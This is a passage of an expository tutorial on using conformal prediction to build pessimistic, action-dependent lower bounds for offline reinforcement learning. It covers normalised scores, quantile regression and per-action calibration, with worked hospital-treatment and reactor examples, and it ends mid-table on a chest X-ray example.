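# Conformal prediction as a source of pessimism for choosing actions in offline reinforcement learning

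## Acting from a fixed dataset, and how conformal prediction bounds an error

Offline reinforcement learning is a way to learn a rule for choosing actions from a fixed record of past actions and their results, without collecting new data. The record usually covers some actions well and others hardly at all, and an action with little data can look far better than it is. A common remedy is to subtract a margin for error from each action's estimated value before comparing them. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can supply these margins. It measures a trained model's errors on data held back from training and uses them to set an error bound that holds with a stated probability.

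### Treatments and records

A hospital might have ten years of records on one disease. Each record gives the patient's condition at a visit (the state, s), the treatment the doctor chose (the action, a) and a number for how the patient fared afterwards, such as a health score from 0 to 100 (the reward, r). A policy is a rule that assigns a treatment, or a probability for each treatment, to every state. The behaviour policy is the one the doctors followed, which they may never have written down. The target policy is the one the hospital wants to evaluate or use.

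If the disease calls for a single decision, only the reward matters. If the patient comes back for further visits, the hospital cares about the return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 per visit. With γ = 0.9, three visits that end in scores of 60, 70 and 80 give a return of 60 + 63 + 64.8 = 187.8. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return from giving treatment a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. If the hospital knew the true Q-values of the best policy, it could pick the treatment with the highest one for each patient, but it has only estimates.

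It could improve them by experiment, as most reinforcement learning does. An online learner acts, observes the result and adjusts. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain why medicine rarely allows this. Accurate simulators of human biology are hard to build, so the experiments would have to happen on real patients, and an online learner makes its worst choices early, when it has seen little. Learning from existing records of ordinary practice puts nobody at further risk.

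The data have two defects, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call distribution shift and limited coverage. The doctors' choices differ from those of the policy the hospital is looking for, and some treatments have little support in the data because they were rarely given to some kinds of patient.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

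Suppose the hospital has one record for each of ten treatments. Every treatment has a true mean reward of 0, and individual results have a standard deviation of 1. Each record gives an unbiased estimate of its treatment's mean, erring upwards as often as downwards. But the highest of the ten estimates is about 1.5 on average, which is all error because the true mean is 0.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, trace the effect to what they call a spurious correlation. The estimation errors and the choice of treatment both depend on the same dataset, so the choice favors treatments whose errors happen to be large and positive. If someone picked the treatment without looking at the data, the errors would average out. Unequal coverage makes the effect worse. An average over N(a) records of treatment a has variance 1/N(a), so estimates for rarely used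 treatments vary the most, and choosing the highest estimate favors those that are too high.

Whether a larger dataset solves this problem depends on which actions the data covers. Chen and colleagues give an example with two treatments whose true means are 1 and 0. Out of N records, N − 1 concern the good treatment and one concerns the bad one. The good treatment's average falls below 1 half of the time, and the single result for the bad treatment reaches 1 with probability at least 0.15. These events are independent, so with probability at least 0.075 the worse treatment has the higher average, and choosing it means a loss of 1. More records of the good treatment don't improve the estimate for the bad one, so the expected loss is at least 0.075 for every N ≥ 2. As N grows, the expected loss approaches about 0.16, the probability that a standard normal draw exceeds 1.

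An online learner would correct this overestimate by giving the bad treatment again, seeing a poor result, and lowering the estimate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) treats this as the central difference between online and offline learning, because an offline learner never gets the evidence that would correct an overestimate. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes overestimation in online learning as benign for exploration, since it leads the learner to actions it has not tried enough, though it can also damage the training of the value networks.

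When patients have several visits, the error also spreads. Many algorithms fit Q(s,a) to the observed reward plus γ times the highest estimated Q-value in the next state s′. That maximum covers all treatments, including ones that no doctor ever gave in s′, whose values the model can only extrapolate. An overestimate there enters the target for the previous visit, and so on back through the treatment history. Levine and colleagues note that these errors accumulate over the rounds of training and can lead to arbitrarily poor policies.

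This failure does not always occur. The same tutorial reports that ordinary Q-learning methods do reasonably well on some kinds of dataset, and cites QT-Opt, a robotic system that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts. Further practice on the robots still improved its results considerably.

### The pessimism rule

Pessimism means choosing the action with the highest lower bound on its value instead of the highest estimate.

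For simple averages, Chen and colleagues compute the lower bound by subtracting √(2 log(4A/δ)/N(a)) from the average for treatment a, where A is the number of treatments, N(a) is the number of records for treatment a, and δ is the accepted probability that any of the bounds fails. Suppose A = 2, δ = 0.1, and the bad treatment has a single record, with a value of 1.5 that is high by chance. The margin for one record is 2.96, so the lower bound is −1.46. The good treatment averages 1.0 over 999 records, so its margin is only 0.09 and its lower bound is 0.91, and the hospital picks it. Online algorithms often add the same kind of margin to the estimate instead, so that the learner tries the actions with the least data.

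Why this works takes two lines. Write R(a) for the true mean of treatment a, L(a) for its lower bound, a* for the best treatment and â for the one with the highest lower bound. Then

R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(a*).

The first step holds because L(â) lies below R(â), and the second because â has the highest lower bound. The right-hand side is the gap between the true value and the lower bound for the best treatment alone. As Jiang and Xie stress, the other treatments drop out, so poor data on some of them does no harm. If the best treatment has hardly any records, the same argument works with any other treatment in place of a*, so the hospital does at least about as well as it would with the best treatment that the records cover properly.

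The strength of this guarantee depends on how often the doctors used the best treatment. In the setting of Chen and colleagues, with mean rewards between 0 and 1, two treatments and 10,000 records, the loss is guaranteed to be at most about 0.12 if half of the records concern the best treatment, and at most about 0.84 if one in a hundred does. The second bound is barely informative, since no loss can exceed 1.

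The first step of the argument requires the bound to be correct *for the treatment that gets chosen*, which nobody knows in advance. Jin and colleagues therefore ask for a margin that, with high probability, exceeds the estimation error at every state and every action at once. They construct one for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Chen and colleagues derive theirs from the normal distribution of the noise. A hospital that uses a neural network to predict outcomes from two hundred measurements per patient can't rely on linearity or normally distributed noise, but it can check how wrong the network's predictions have been.

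### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does this checking in a way that gives a guarantee. The most common version splits the data in two. For a single treatment decision, it works as follows.

1. Train a model on the first part of the records. It predicts an outcome f(s,a) for a patient in state s who receives treatment a. Any model will do, and after this step it stays fixed.
2. Apply the model to the second part, the calibration set, which contains n records. For each one compute a nonconformity score, a number that says how wrong the model was. Here the score is the estimate minus the observed outcome, V = f(s,a) − y, so a large positive score marks a patient who did much worse than predicted.
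3. Sort the n scores in ascending order and take the one of rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up and α is the accepted probability of failure. This is the conformal quantile, q̂.
4. For a new patient, subtract: the outcome will be at least f(s,a) − q̂, with probability at least 1 − α.

The score can be chosen freely. Many applications use the absolute error, which gives a two-sided interval. Only overestimates matter for pessimism, so a one-sided score is enough, and the whole error allowance α applies to overestimates.

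Suppose the calibration set has 19 patients and α = 0.1. Then k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, so q̂ is the 18th smallest score, or the second largest. If the sorted scores are −14, −11, −9, −7, −6, −4, −3, −1, 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 13, 16 and 24, then q̂ = 16. If the model predicts a health score of 70 for the next patient, the lower bound is 70 − 16 = 54.

The proof that this works, which *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) calls standard, ranks the new patient's unknown score together with the 19 known ones. If all 20 patients come from the same source and their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 20 (largest). It is at most q̂ exactly when its rank is 18 or lower, which has probability 18/20 = 0.9. A score of at most q̂ means f(s,a) − y ≤ q̂, which rearranges to y ≥ f(s,a) − q̂.

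For general n, the same count gives a probability of k/(n+1), which is never below 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n+1). Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives this value exactly. Ties between scores can only raise this probability. The "+1" matters in small samples. With α = 0.1 and 10 calibration scores, the conformal rank is 10, which gives a probability of 10/11. The ordinary 90 per cent point, the 9th smallest score, would give only 9/11, or 82 per cent. With 8 scores the required rank is 9, which doesn't exist, so Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set q̂ to infinity. The bound is then minus infinity, which always holds but is uninformative. A finite bound at α = 0.1 therefore needs at least 9 calibration scores.

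The property just proved is called marginal coverage because the 90 per cent is an average over all patients and over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. Coverage can be lower for a particular kind of patient or with a particular calibration set. With 19 independent patients and no ties, about 8 calibration sets in 100 yield a bound whose true coverage is below 80 per cent. This happens when at least 18 of the 19 scores fall below the 80th percentile of the score distribution. Other sets yield more than 90 per cent, which brings the average to 90.

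### What the guarantee assumes

The proof used one fact about the data, that the new score is equally likely to take any rank. This rests on the assumption of exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. So are patients picked at random, without replacement, from a fixed register, although those draws are not independent. The assumption may well fail if the hospital has changed its equipment since the calibration data were collected, or if it now sees older patients.

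Exchangeability is also the reason for the split. If the model had trained on the calibration patients, it would tend to fit them better than a new patient, and the new patient's score would no longer be exchangeable with theirs. Marques shows that once the training part is fixed, shuffling the remaining cases shuffles only their scores, so the rank argument holds. Full conformal prediction avoids the split by trying candidate values for the missing outcome and including each one in the fit as an extra data point. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) treats the split method as a special case of full conformal prediction. The split leaves less data for training, but the hospital trains its model only once.

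The guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it assumes no particular shape for the distribution of outcomes and holds at the actual n, not only in the limit of large samples. It also holds when the model is poor. A model that predicts 70 for every patient whatever the treatment still gets a bound with 90 per cent coverage, but the scores and q̂ will be large, and the bound will be too low to be useful. A more accurate model gives a tighter bound, but the coverage guarantee comes from the ranks of the scores. The guarantee still requires exchangeability, which is a substantial assumption. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) drops this assumption and works with a weaker target, coverage of 1 − α − η, where η is an extra allowance for failure that should be small.

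In the treatment case, the assumption covers the treatments as well as the patients. The calibration scores come from treatments the doctors picked, so the 90 per cent guarantee applies to a new patient whose treatment is picked by the same doctors in the same way. But the hospital wants to compute the bound f(s,a) − q̂ for every available treatment, including those the doctors would have avoided, and give the patient the treatment with the highest bound.

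Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, considers someone who must act without knowing the true state of the world but has a set of candidate states that, given what they have observed, contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. If they choose the action whose worst result over that set is best, they will do at least as well as that worst result with probability at least 1 − α, because they do so whenever the set contains the true state. This result uses the same set for every action and assumes coverage for the observation actually made. Conformal prediction by itself gives coverage only on average over observations, and Simeone reports that a similar result then holds for a suitably averaged objective. The hospital's bounds also differ from Simeone's set because each one concerns the outcome of a single treatment, and comparing them determines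 which treatment the patient gets. The hospital is more likely to pick a treatment whose bound is too high, so a 90 per cent guarantee for each treatment's bound doesn't carry over to the treatment it picks.

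## Turning a conformal quantile into a penalty on actions

Write Q̂(s,a) for the model's estimate of how a patient in state s will fare under treatment a. The simplest way to use the conformal quantile q̂ is to subtract it from every estimate and give the treatment with the highest result. But for any two treatments a and b,

[Q̂(s,a) − q̂] − [Q̂(s,b) − q̂] = Q̂(s,a) − Q̂(s,b),

so the order of the treatments stays the same however large q̂ is. Suppose three treatments have estimates of 10, 12 and 9. A common penalty of 3 turns these into 7, 9 and 6, and the second treatment still comes first. Plain split conformal prediction therefore adds no pessimism to a one-step choice. The hospital learns how far its estimates may be off, and then treats the patient exactly as it would have done without knowing.

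Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, call the constant width of these bounds a major limitation of the standard method. They were concerned with prediction, where a constant width makes some intervals longer than necessary. It is a worse problem for choosing between actions, because subtracting the same penalty from every action leaves their ranking unchanged. The same happens if the penalty varies between patients but not between treatments. A common penalty matters only when the hospital compares a bound with something that carries no penalty. For example, if the hospital treats only when the benefit exceeds 10, it would treat based on the estimate of 12 but not based on the bound of 9.

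A penalty that is almost the same for every action can do little more than break ties between actions with nearly equal estimated returns. Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, give an example from a simulated chemical reactor. Their controller starts the reactor up by choosing a feed rate and a coolant temperature every 30 minutes, using returns estimated from 100 logged start-ups. An earlier version subtracted a penalty for unfamiliar combinations of state and action. In one logged state, the estimated return varied by 247 units across the possible actions, and the penalty varied by 0.024. Yet 4 of 15 simulated start-ups failed without the penalty, and none failed with it. Near-ties were common because the estimates came from decision trees, which predict the same return over whole ranges of actions.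 When the researchers multiplied the penalty's weight by 10,000, the penalty varied about as much as the estimates. Again no run failed, and the lowest return rose from 12,411 to 13,013.

The penalty has to be clearly larger for one action than for another to overturn a real difference between their estimates. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) argues for lowering the estimates of rarely tried actions more than those of common ones. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual form, a penalty proportional to the estimation uncertainty at each state and action. Conformal prediction offers at least three ways to make the penalty differ between actions.

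### Normalised scores

Suppose the model comes with an uncertainty scale σ(s,a), its own positive estimate of how large its error may be at a state and action. The hospital can divide each calibration error by this number:

Vᵢ = (Q̂(sᵢ,aᵢ) − yᵢ) / σ(sᵢ,aᵢ).

It then takes the conformal quantile q̂ of these scores, at the same rank as before, and computes the lower bound

L(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − q̂·σ(s,a).

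Now q̂ is measured in units of σ instead of health points, so an overestimate of 6 points counts as 1.5 where σ is 4 and as 6 where σ is 1. The coverage proof still works as long as the hospital fixes both Q̂ and σ before it looks at the calibration set, because the new score is then equally likely to take any rank. The inequality V ≤ q̂ rearranges to y ≥ Q̂(s,a) − q̂·σ(s,a).

Give the three treatments σ's of 1, 4 and 0.5, and let q̂ be 1.5.

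| Treatment | Estimate | σ | Estimate − 3 | Estimate − 1.5σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Second | 12 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Third | 9 | 0.5 | 6 | 8.25 |

The second treatment falls from first place to last, and the first treatment wins. In general, a has a higher bound than b exactly when

Q̂(s,a) − Q̂(s,b) > q̂·[σ(s,a) − σ(s,b)].

The second treatment's estimate is 2 points higher than the first's, but its σ is larger by 3, which makes its penalty 4.5 points larger. The rule selects the first treatment for any q̂ between 2/3 and 2, so the choice also depends on α. The rule is pessimistic only if q̂ is positive. At α = 0.1, q̂ will be positive unless the model underestimated about nine in ten of the calibration outcomes.

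The hospital still has to estimate σ. Romano and colleagues describe a version in which a second model learns to predict the size of the first model's errors on the training data. They point out that training makes these errors small, so they are a poor guide to the errors on new patients. A neural network that nearly memorises its training data has errors close to zero there, but may have large errors on new patients. If the true spread of outcomes is the same everywhere, estimating σ also adds noise and makes the intervals wider than plain conformal ones.

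A common fix is to add a constant γ to σ so that no score has a tiny denominator. Romano and colleagues set γ to 1 in their experiments and found that this worked considerably better than 0. But a large enough γ makes the penalty nearly the same for every action, which removes the pessimism even though the coverage guarantee still holds. When γ is large compared with σ, dividing by σ + γ is almost the same as dividing by γ, so the quantile is close to the plain one divided by γ. Multiplying it by σ + γ then gives roughly the plain quantile for every action.

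### Conformalised quantile regression

In Romano and colleagues' own method, the hospital trains a model t(s,a) to predict a low quantile of the outcome directly, without using σ. For α = 0.1, about 90 per cent of patients in state s who receive treatment a should do better than t(s,a).

An asymmetric loss function makes this possible. For a prediction t and an outcome y, the pinball loss is

- α·(y − t) if the outcome is above the prediction,
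- (1 − α)·(t − y) if it is below.

With α = 0.1, each point of overestimation adds 0.9 to the loss and each point of underestimation adds 0.1. Raising t slightly therefore increases the loss at a rate of 0.9 for every outcome below t and reduces it at a rate of 0.1 for every outcome above. These effects balance when one outcome in ten lies below t. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* notes that this loss is easy to put on top of almost any existing model.

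A learned quantile has no guarantee of its own. In the experiments of Romano and colleagues, quantile networks without calibration covered 88.5 per cent of outcomes on average instead of 90, and the authors cite other work in which coverage fell well below 50 per cent with unlucky settings. So they add a conformal correction. For a lower bound alone, the score and the bound are

Vᵢ = t(sᵢ,aᵢ) − yᵢ and L(s,a) = t(s,a) − q̂,

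where q̂ is again the conformal quantile of the scores.

A learned quantile that is too high gives a positive q̂, which lowers the bound, and one that is too low gives a negative q̂, which raises it.

This q̂ is the same for every action, so by the argument above it can't change their order. If the learned tenth percentiles of the three treatments are 8.7, 7 and 8.1, a correction of 0.4 gives 8.3, 6.6 and 7.7, and the first treatment is still the highest. All of the pessimism that affects the choice therefore comes from t. A hospital that only needed to choose treatments, without stating coverage, could skip the correction and each patient would still get the same treatment.

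Romano and colleagues compared conformalised quantile regression with the alternatives on eleven regression datasets, using two-sided intervals at α = 0.1. With neural networks, the average interval length was 2.16 for plain split conformal prediction, 1.81 for normalised scores and 1.40 for conformalised quantile regression, all with coverage close to 90 per cent. Correcting the two ends separately, as the lower bound above requires, raised the last figure to 1.58. The shorter intervals suggest that the learned quantiles follow the real spread of outcomes more closely than σ does. But these experiments did not involve choosing actions, and the test cases came from the same source as the training data, so they provide little evidence about treatments that the doctors avoided.

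### A separate quantile for each action

The hospital can also sort the calibration records by treatment and calibrate each group on its own. With n_a records of treatment a, it uses the plain score Q̂(sᵢ,aᵢ) − yᵢ, and

q̂_a = the score of rank ⌈(n_a+1)(1−α)⌉ among the n_a scores, L(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − q̂_a.

Quantiles of 1.5, 6 and 0.75 for the three treatments would give the bounds 8.5, 6 and 8.25 again, this time from measured errors and without any σ. If future patients who get treatment a from the same doctors are exchangeable with those in the records, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − α for each treatment separately, so high coverage on a common treatment can't offset low coverage on a rare one. Each treatment therefore needs enough data of its own. At α = 0.1, a treatment with fewer than nine calibration records gets an infinite penalty.

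The penalty q̂_a is also the same for every patient. If the model predicts the second treatment well for young patients and badly for old ones, both groups still get the penalty of 6. Using normalised scores with a separate quantile for each treatment gives L(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − q̂_a·σ(s,a), where the penalty can vary with both patient and treatment. Separate quantiles do not work directly for actions such as coolant temperatures, because hardly any two records share exactly the same action. The engineer would have to group similar temperatures first.

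*Conformal bandits* (Cuonzo and Deliu, 2025) builds a separate conformal interval for each action in an online problem, where the learner keeps collecting data. It ranks the actions by a weighted average of the upper and lower ends of their intervals. Putting all the weight on the upper end gives a fully optimistic rule that explores, while using only the lower end gives the pessimistic rule that an offline learner needs.

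### The order comes from σ, the scale from calibration

With normalised scores, the overall scale of σ doesn't affect the penalty. If a model's σ is ten times too small everywhere, every score is ten times larger and so is q̂, which leaves the product q̂·σ(s,a) unchanged. The hospital needs σ only for the *relative* size of the penalties, and the calibration data fix their overall size, which people otherwise tune by hand. In *UNIQ*, Upadhyay (2026) uses a conformal quantile only to scale the disagreement among several networks, and doesn't claim a guarantee for individual states.

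A penalty scale chosen by hand can be too small or too large. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained a four-legged robot inside a learned simulator. They used five predictors to forecast the robot's next state and subtracted λ times the predictors' disagreement from the simulated reward. With λ at 0.5 or less, the robot earned high rewards in the simulator but often stumbled, collided or failed to walk under the real dynamics. With λ at 2 or more, it stayed where the predictors agreed and became too cautious.

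Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured how well this disagreement estimates uncertainty, using the released model and ten recorded 20-second episodes. The disagreement ranked the errors well. Its rank correlation with actual error, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, was 0.90 over forecasts of up to 100 steps and 0.83 for forecasts one step ahead.

The scale was much too small. If the errors followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, 68 per cent of them would be smaller than σ, but only 16 per cent were at one step and 4.6 per cent over 100 steps. To reach 68 per cent, Singh had to multiply σ by 6.6 at one step, by 31 at 100 steps and by 42 at 368 steps. A fixed weight could correct for the factor of 6.6, but not for a factor that grows with the length of the forecast.

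The ensemble's design partly explains this. The five predictors share 89 per cent of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes, which their disagreement can't reveal. The released code also feeds the average of the five forecasts back to every predictor at each step, which stops their differences from building up along with the error. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own forecasts, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 per cent.

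Singh then rescaled σ with a separate multiplier for each forecast length, much like the normalised scores above. When fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth, the multipliers brought coverage to within ten percentage points of 68 per cent at every length. But at 100 steps, twice the rescaled σ covered only 84 per cent of the errors instead of the expected 95, because large errors were more common than under a normal distribution. A 95 per cent bound should therefore use the quantile at that level instead of doubling the 68 per cent one. The test itself is also open to doubt because nobody knows whether the released model had trained on those ten episodes. For models that Singh trained from scratch and tested on unseen episodes, the multipliers gave acceptable coverage in only 72 of 180 separate checks, although pooled coverage at 100 steps was 67 per cent.

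The study covers one robot, one gait and one dataset, and its errors concern predicted movements, not the values of actions. Singh trained no policy, so we don't know how the wrong scale would affect the robot's behaviour. The good ranking also may not carry over to choosing actions, because the correlations compare different moments along recorded trajectories, whereas a choice depends on how σ differs between actions *in the same state*, including actions that nobody recorded.

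Even a perfect ranking of the actions by σ isn't enough. If the σ's of the three treatments change from 1, 4 and 0.5 to 1, 1.2 and 0.5, their ranking stays the same, but the second treatment now keeps the highest bound until q̂ reaches about 4.3, where the third overtakes it. Calibration can only multiply all the σ's by the same number, so it can't restore the 4 to 1 ratio between the second and the first.

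A more serious failure occurs when σ is small where data is absent. Suppose hardly any patient like this one ever received the second treatment, and all the networks in the ensemble extrapolate to 12 in the same way. Their disagreement might be 0.5 instead of 4. With q̂ = 1.5, the bound is 12 − 0.75 = 11.25, and the hospital picks the treatment it knows least about. The calibration set has almost no such cases, so they barely affect q̂. Raising q̂ makes the problem worse, because the second treatment's σ is now smaller than the first's and its lead is 2 + 0.5q̂. The count-based margins from the linear and tabular theory avoid this problem because they grow by construction when records are few, whereas a learned σ isn't guaranteed to.

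Chan and colleagues encountered a version of this problem. They replaced the decision trees and old penalty used for the reactor with a Gaussian process, a regression method that gives both a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the expected return, and chose actions by μ − κσ, with κ set by hand. They tried two such models with different assumptions about how smoothly returns vary. On five held-out start-ups, each model explained about 98 per cent of the variance, and 94 per cent of the returns fell inside each model's 95 per cent intervals. Recalibrating on those runs would have changed either model's intervals very little.

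The two models behaved very differently in use, though both were dangerous without a penalty. With no penalty, the first model failed in 13 of 15 runs, typically by raising the coolant to 400 K until the reactor overheated, although no logged start-up had gone above 344.4 K. With κ at 0.5 or more, it had no failures in 60 runs. The second model still failed in 12 of 15 runs at κ = 0.25, and for κ between 0.5 and 2 its typical run was outside the range of the data for all of the time after the first 20 hours. It stayed almost entirely within that range only at κ = 3.

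The second model's σ rose away from the data, but not enough. In states it reached at κ = 0.5, the highest estimate was 200 to 400 units above the estimates for the logged actions. Its σ there was about 200, against less than 30 for the logged actions, so the penalty differed by at most 100 units and couldn't cancel the overestimate. The researchers also trained the two models differently, so the smoothness assumption may not be the whole explanation. Either way, an engineer could not have used errors on held-out logged data to determine which model needed the larger κ.

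### How a valid lower bound limits the loss

The loss limit for simple averages carries over to these bounds. Write Q(a) for the true value of treatment a for one patient, a* for the best treatment and â for the one with the highest bound. If every bound lies below the true value, the loss is at most Q(a*) − L(a*). Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, reach this limit by splitting the loss into three parts:

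Q(a*) − Q(â) = [Q(a*) − L(a*)] + [L(a*) − L(â)] + [L(â) − Q(â)].

The middle bracket is never positive, and the last one is positive only if the bound for â fails.

Suppose the true values of the three treatments are 9.5, 6.5 and 9. The bounds 8.5, 6 and 8.25 all hold, and the loss is at most 9.5 − 8.5 = 1. The actual loss is zero, since the first treatment is both the best and the one chosen.

The same inequality applies to a common penalty. A penalty of 3 isn't valid here because it gives the second treatment a bound of 9, which is above its true value of 6.5. For all three bounds to hold, the common penalty has to be at least 5.5, the largest overestimate among the three treatments. With a penalty of 5.5, the first treatment's bound is 4.5, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 5. The hospital still picks the second treatment and loses 3. Both sets of bounds are valid, but the common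 penalty lowers the well-understood treatment's bound because of the error on the poorly understood one.

Validity alone is therefore worth little, since a bound of minus infinity is always valid. Li, Ma and Srebro build this into their definition, which asks for a set of plausible reward models that, with high probability, both contains the true one and stays below a stated size. With normalised scores, the gap at the best action is

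Q(a*) − L(a*) = [Q(a*) − Q̂(a*)] + q̂·σ(a*).

If the model also never *underestimates* by more than q̂·σ, this is at most 2q̂·σ(a*). Chan and colleagues use this two-sided version to compare their controller's chosen action with any other, including the one a human operator would have taken. Ignoring a small penalty for abrupt changes in the controls, the chosen action is worse than the alternative by at most 2κ times the alternative's σ. They call this a heuristic justification, not a guarantee, because the assumption is hardest to satisfy at the chosen action, which the controller picked for its high bound.

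The three-part split also shows how much is lost when a bound fails. If the ensemble wrongly agrees on the second treatment, that treatment's bound is 11.25 and its true value is 6.5. The three brackets are then 1, −2.75 and 4.75, which add up to a loss of 3, all of it caused by the failed bound. A failed bound on a treatment that isn't chosen causes no such loss. If the best treatment's bound is above its true value, that only makes the treatment easier to choose. A conformal guarantee for each bound separately doesn't imply that all of them hold at once.

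Even when its loss is guaranteed to be small, pessimism can do worse than picking the highest estimate. If the true values were 8.6, 11 and 9, all three bounds would still hold, and the hospital would again pick the first treatment. It would lose 2.4 by passing over the second, which has the highest estimate. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reports that, in problems without states, picking the highest estimate, the highest upper bound or the highest lower bound all have the best possible worst-case performance, and each can beat the others on particular problems. Pessimism does better when the data often include good actions.

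The inequality also requires L(a) to lie below Q(a), the *expected* outcome of a treatment, but the conformal bounds in this section are only guaranteed to lie below a single patient's outcome with probability 1 − α.

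## Bounding an average or bounding an outcome

Suppose two treatments raise a health score by normally distributed amounts. The variable treatment has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, and the steady treatment has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. These distributions are the same for every patient.

The hospital can bound each treatment's *mean* outcome. With n records and a known standard deviation σ, it subtracts 1.28σ/√n from the average recorded outcome, and the result lies below the true mean with probability 0.9. Or it can bound the next patient's *outcome* by applying split conformal prediction to each treatment separately. The model predicts the same number for every patient, so that number cancels when the hospital subtracts q̂ from the prediction, and the bound is one of the recorded outcomes. With 100 records and α = 0.1, it is the tenth lowest.

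Averaged over many possible datasets, the bounds are:

| Records per treatment | Mean, variable | Mean, steady | Outcome, variable | Outcome, steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 | 4.4 | −∞ | −∞ |
| 9 | 5.7 | 4.6 | −4.9 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 4.9 | −3.0 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 9.87 | 4.99 | −2.8 | 3.7 |

With four records, the bounds on the mean favour the steady treatment, because the hospital knows too little about the variable one. With nine, they favour the variable treatment, and more data widens its lead. The outcome bounds favour the steady treatment however much data there is. They tend to the tenth percentile of each distribution, which is 10 − 12.8 = −2.8 for the variable treatment and 5 − 1.3 = 3.7 for the steady one. These percentiles depend on the mean and spread of each treatment's outcomes, not on how much the hospital knows. The variable treatment would need a mean above 16.5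 for its tenth percentile to be the higher one.

The theory of pessimism is about the mean. Jin and colleagues define a valid margin as one that exceeds the error in the estimate of the expected reward plus the expected value of what follows. In their linear setting, if the data covers the best policy well, the bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded trajectories, so four times as much data halves it. A hospital that follows the outcome bounds in the example loses 5 points of expected improvement per patient, and collecting more data does not reduce that loss.

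The two kinds of bound lead to different choices here only because the treatments differ in how much their outcomes vary. If both had a standard deviation of 10, the outcome bounds would tend to −2.8 and −7.8, and the variable treatment would be chosen. Equal chance variation lowers both bounds by the same amount, like the common penalty in the previous section, so it can't change their order. If outcomes involved no chance, each would equal its expected value, and the calibration errors would come entirely from the model. In general, a conformal score combines the model's error with chance variation, and one recorded outcome isn't enough to separate them.

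### Caution about chance as a goal

Preferring the steady treatment is a mistake if the hospital wants the highest expected outcome, the usual aim in reinforcement learning. Over 1,000 patients, the variable treatment adds about 10,000 points in total, with a standard deviation of 316, while the steady one adds about 5,000. Good and bad luck almost cancel out across patients, so the outcome bound protects against a risk that has little effect on the total.

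Each patient gets only one outcome. Under the variable treatment, 26 per cent of patients gain less than 3.7 points and 16 per cent end up worse than they started. Under the steady treatment, 10 per cent gain less than 3.7 points and almost nobody gets worse. A frail patient could reasonably choose the steady treatment even if they knew both distributions exactly. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, a 2022 paper on predicting outcomes under a new policy from logged data, makes a similar case for bounding outcomes, because an expectation doesn't show how the policy does for a specific case or how uncertain the outcome is.

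An outcome's value at risk is the level it reaches or exceeds with probability 1 − α. In the example, this is −2.8 for the variable treatment and 3.7 for the steady one, which are also the limits of the conformal bounds. Choosing the treatment with the highest conformal bound therefore approximates choosing the one with the highest value at risk.

Simeone notes that value at risk limits how often bad outcomes occur but not how bad they are. Suppose a treatment adds 10 points for 95 per cent of patients and kills the other 5 per cent, and the hospital scores each death as −1,000. At α = 0.1 the treatment's value at risk is 10, higher than for either treatment above, although its mean is −40.5. Its conditional value at risk, the average over the worst tenth of outcomes, is −495, which does reflect the deaths. A valid bound on the outcome can therefore lie far *above* the mean, so it isn't always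 a cautious substitute for a bound on the mean.

### Prediction sets and the max-min rule

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, take value at risk as the goal and ask how someone with that goal should use a conformal prediction. In their setting a patient has observed features x and an unknown label y, such as the true diagnosis. A known utility function u(a,y) gives the value of each action a under each label. The decision maker wants a policy a(x) together with a utility certificate ν(x), a promised level of utility that satisfies

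Pr[u(a(X),Y) ≥ ν(X)] ≥ 1 − α.

The aim is to maximize the average certificate. The probability is an average over patients because, as with conformal coverage, a finite sample can't give a useful guarantee for each patient without further assumptions.

Suppose conformal prediction supplies a set C(x) that contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. The max-min rule is the one described earlier for Simeone's set of candidate states. It picks the action whose worst utility over the set is highest:

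a(x) = argmax over a of min over y in C(x) of u(a,y).

As before, the patient gets at least that worst utility whenever the set contains the true label, so that utility is a valid certificate. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for α below 0.5, no other rule based only on the sets has a better worst case over all data distributions consistent with the coverage guarantee.

They illustrate the rule with chest X-rays and these utilities:

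| True condition | Do nothing | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
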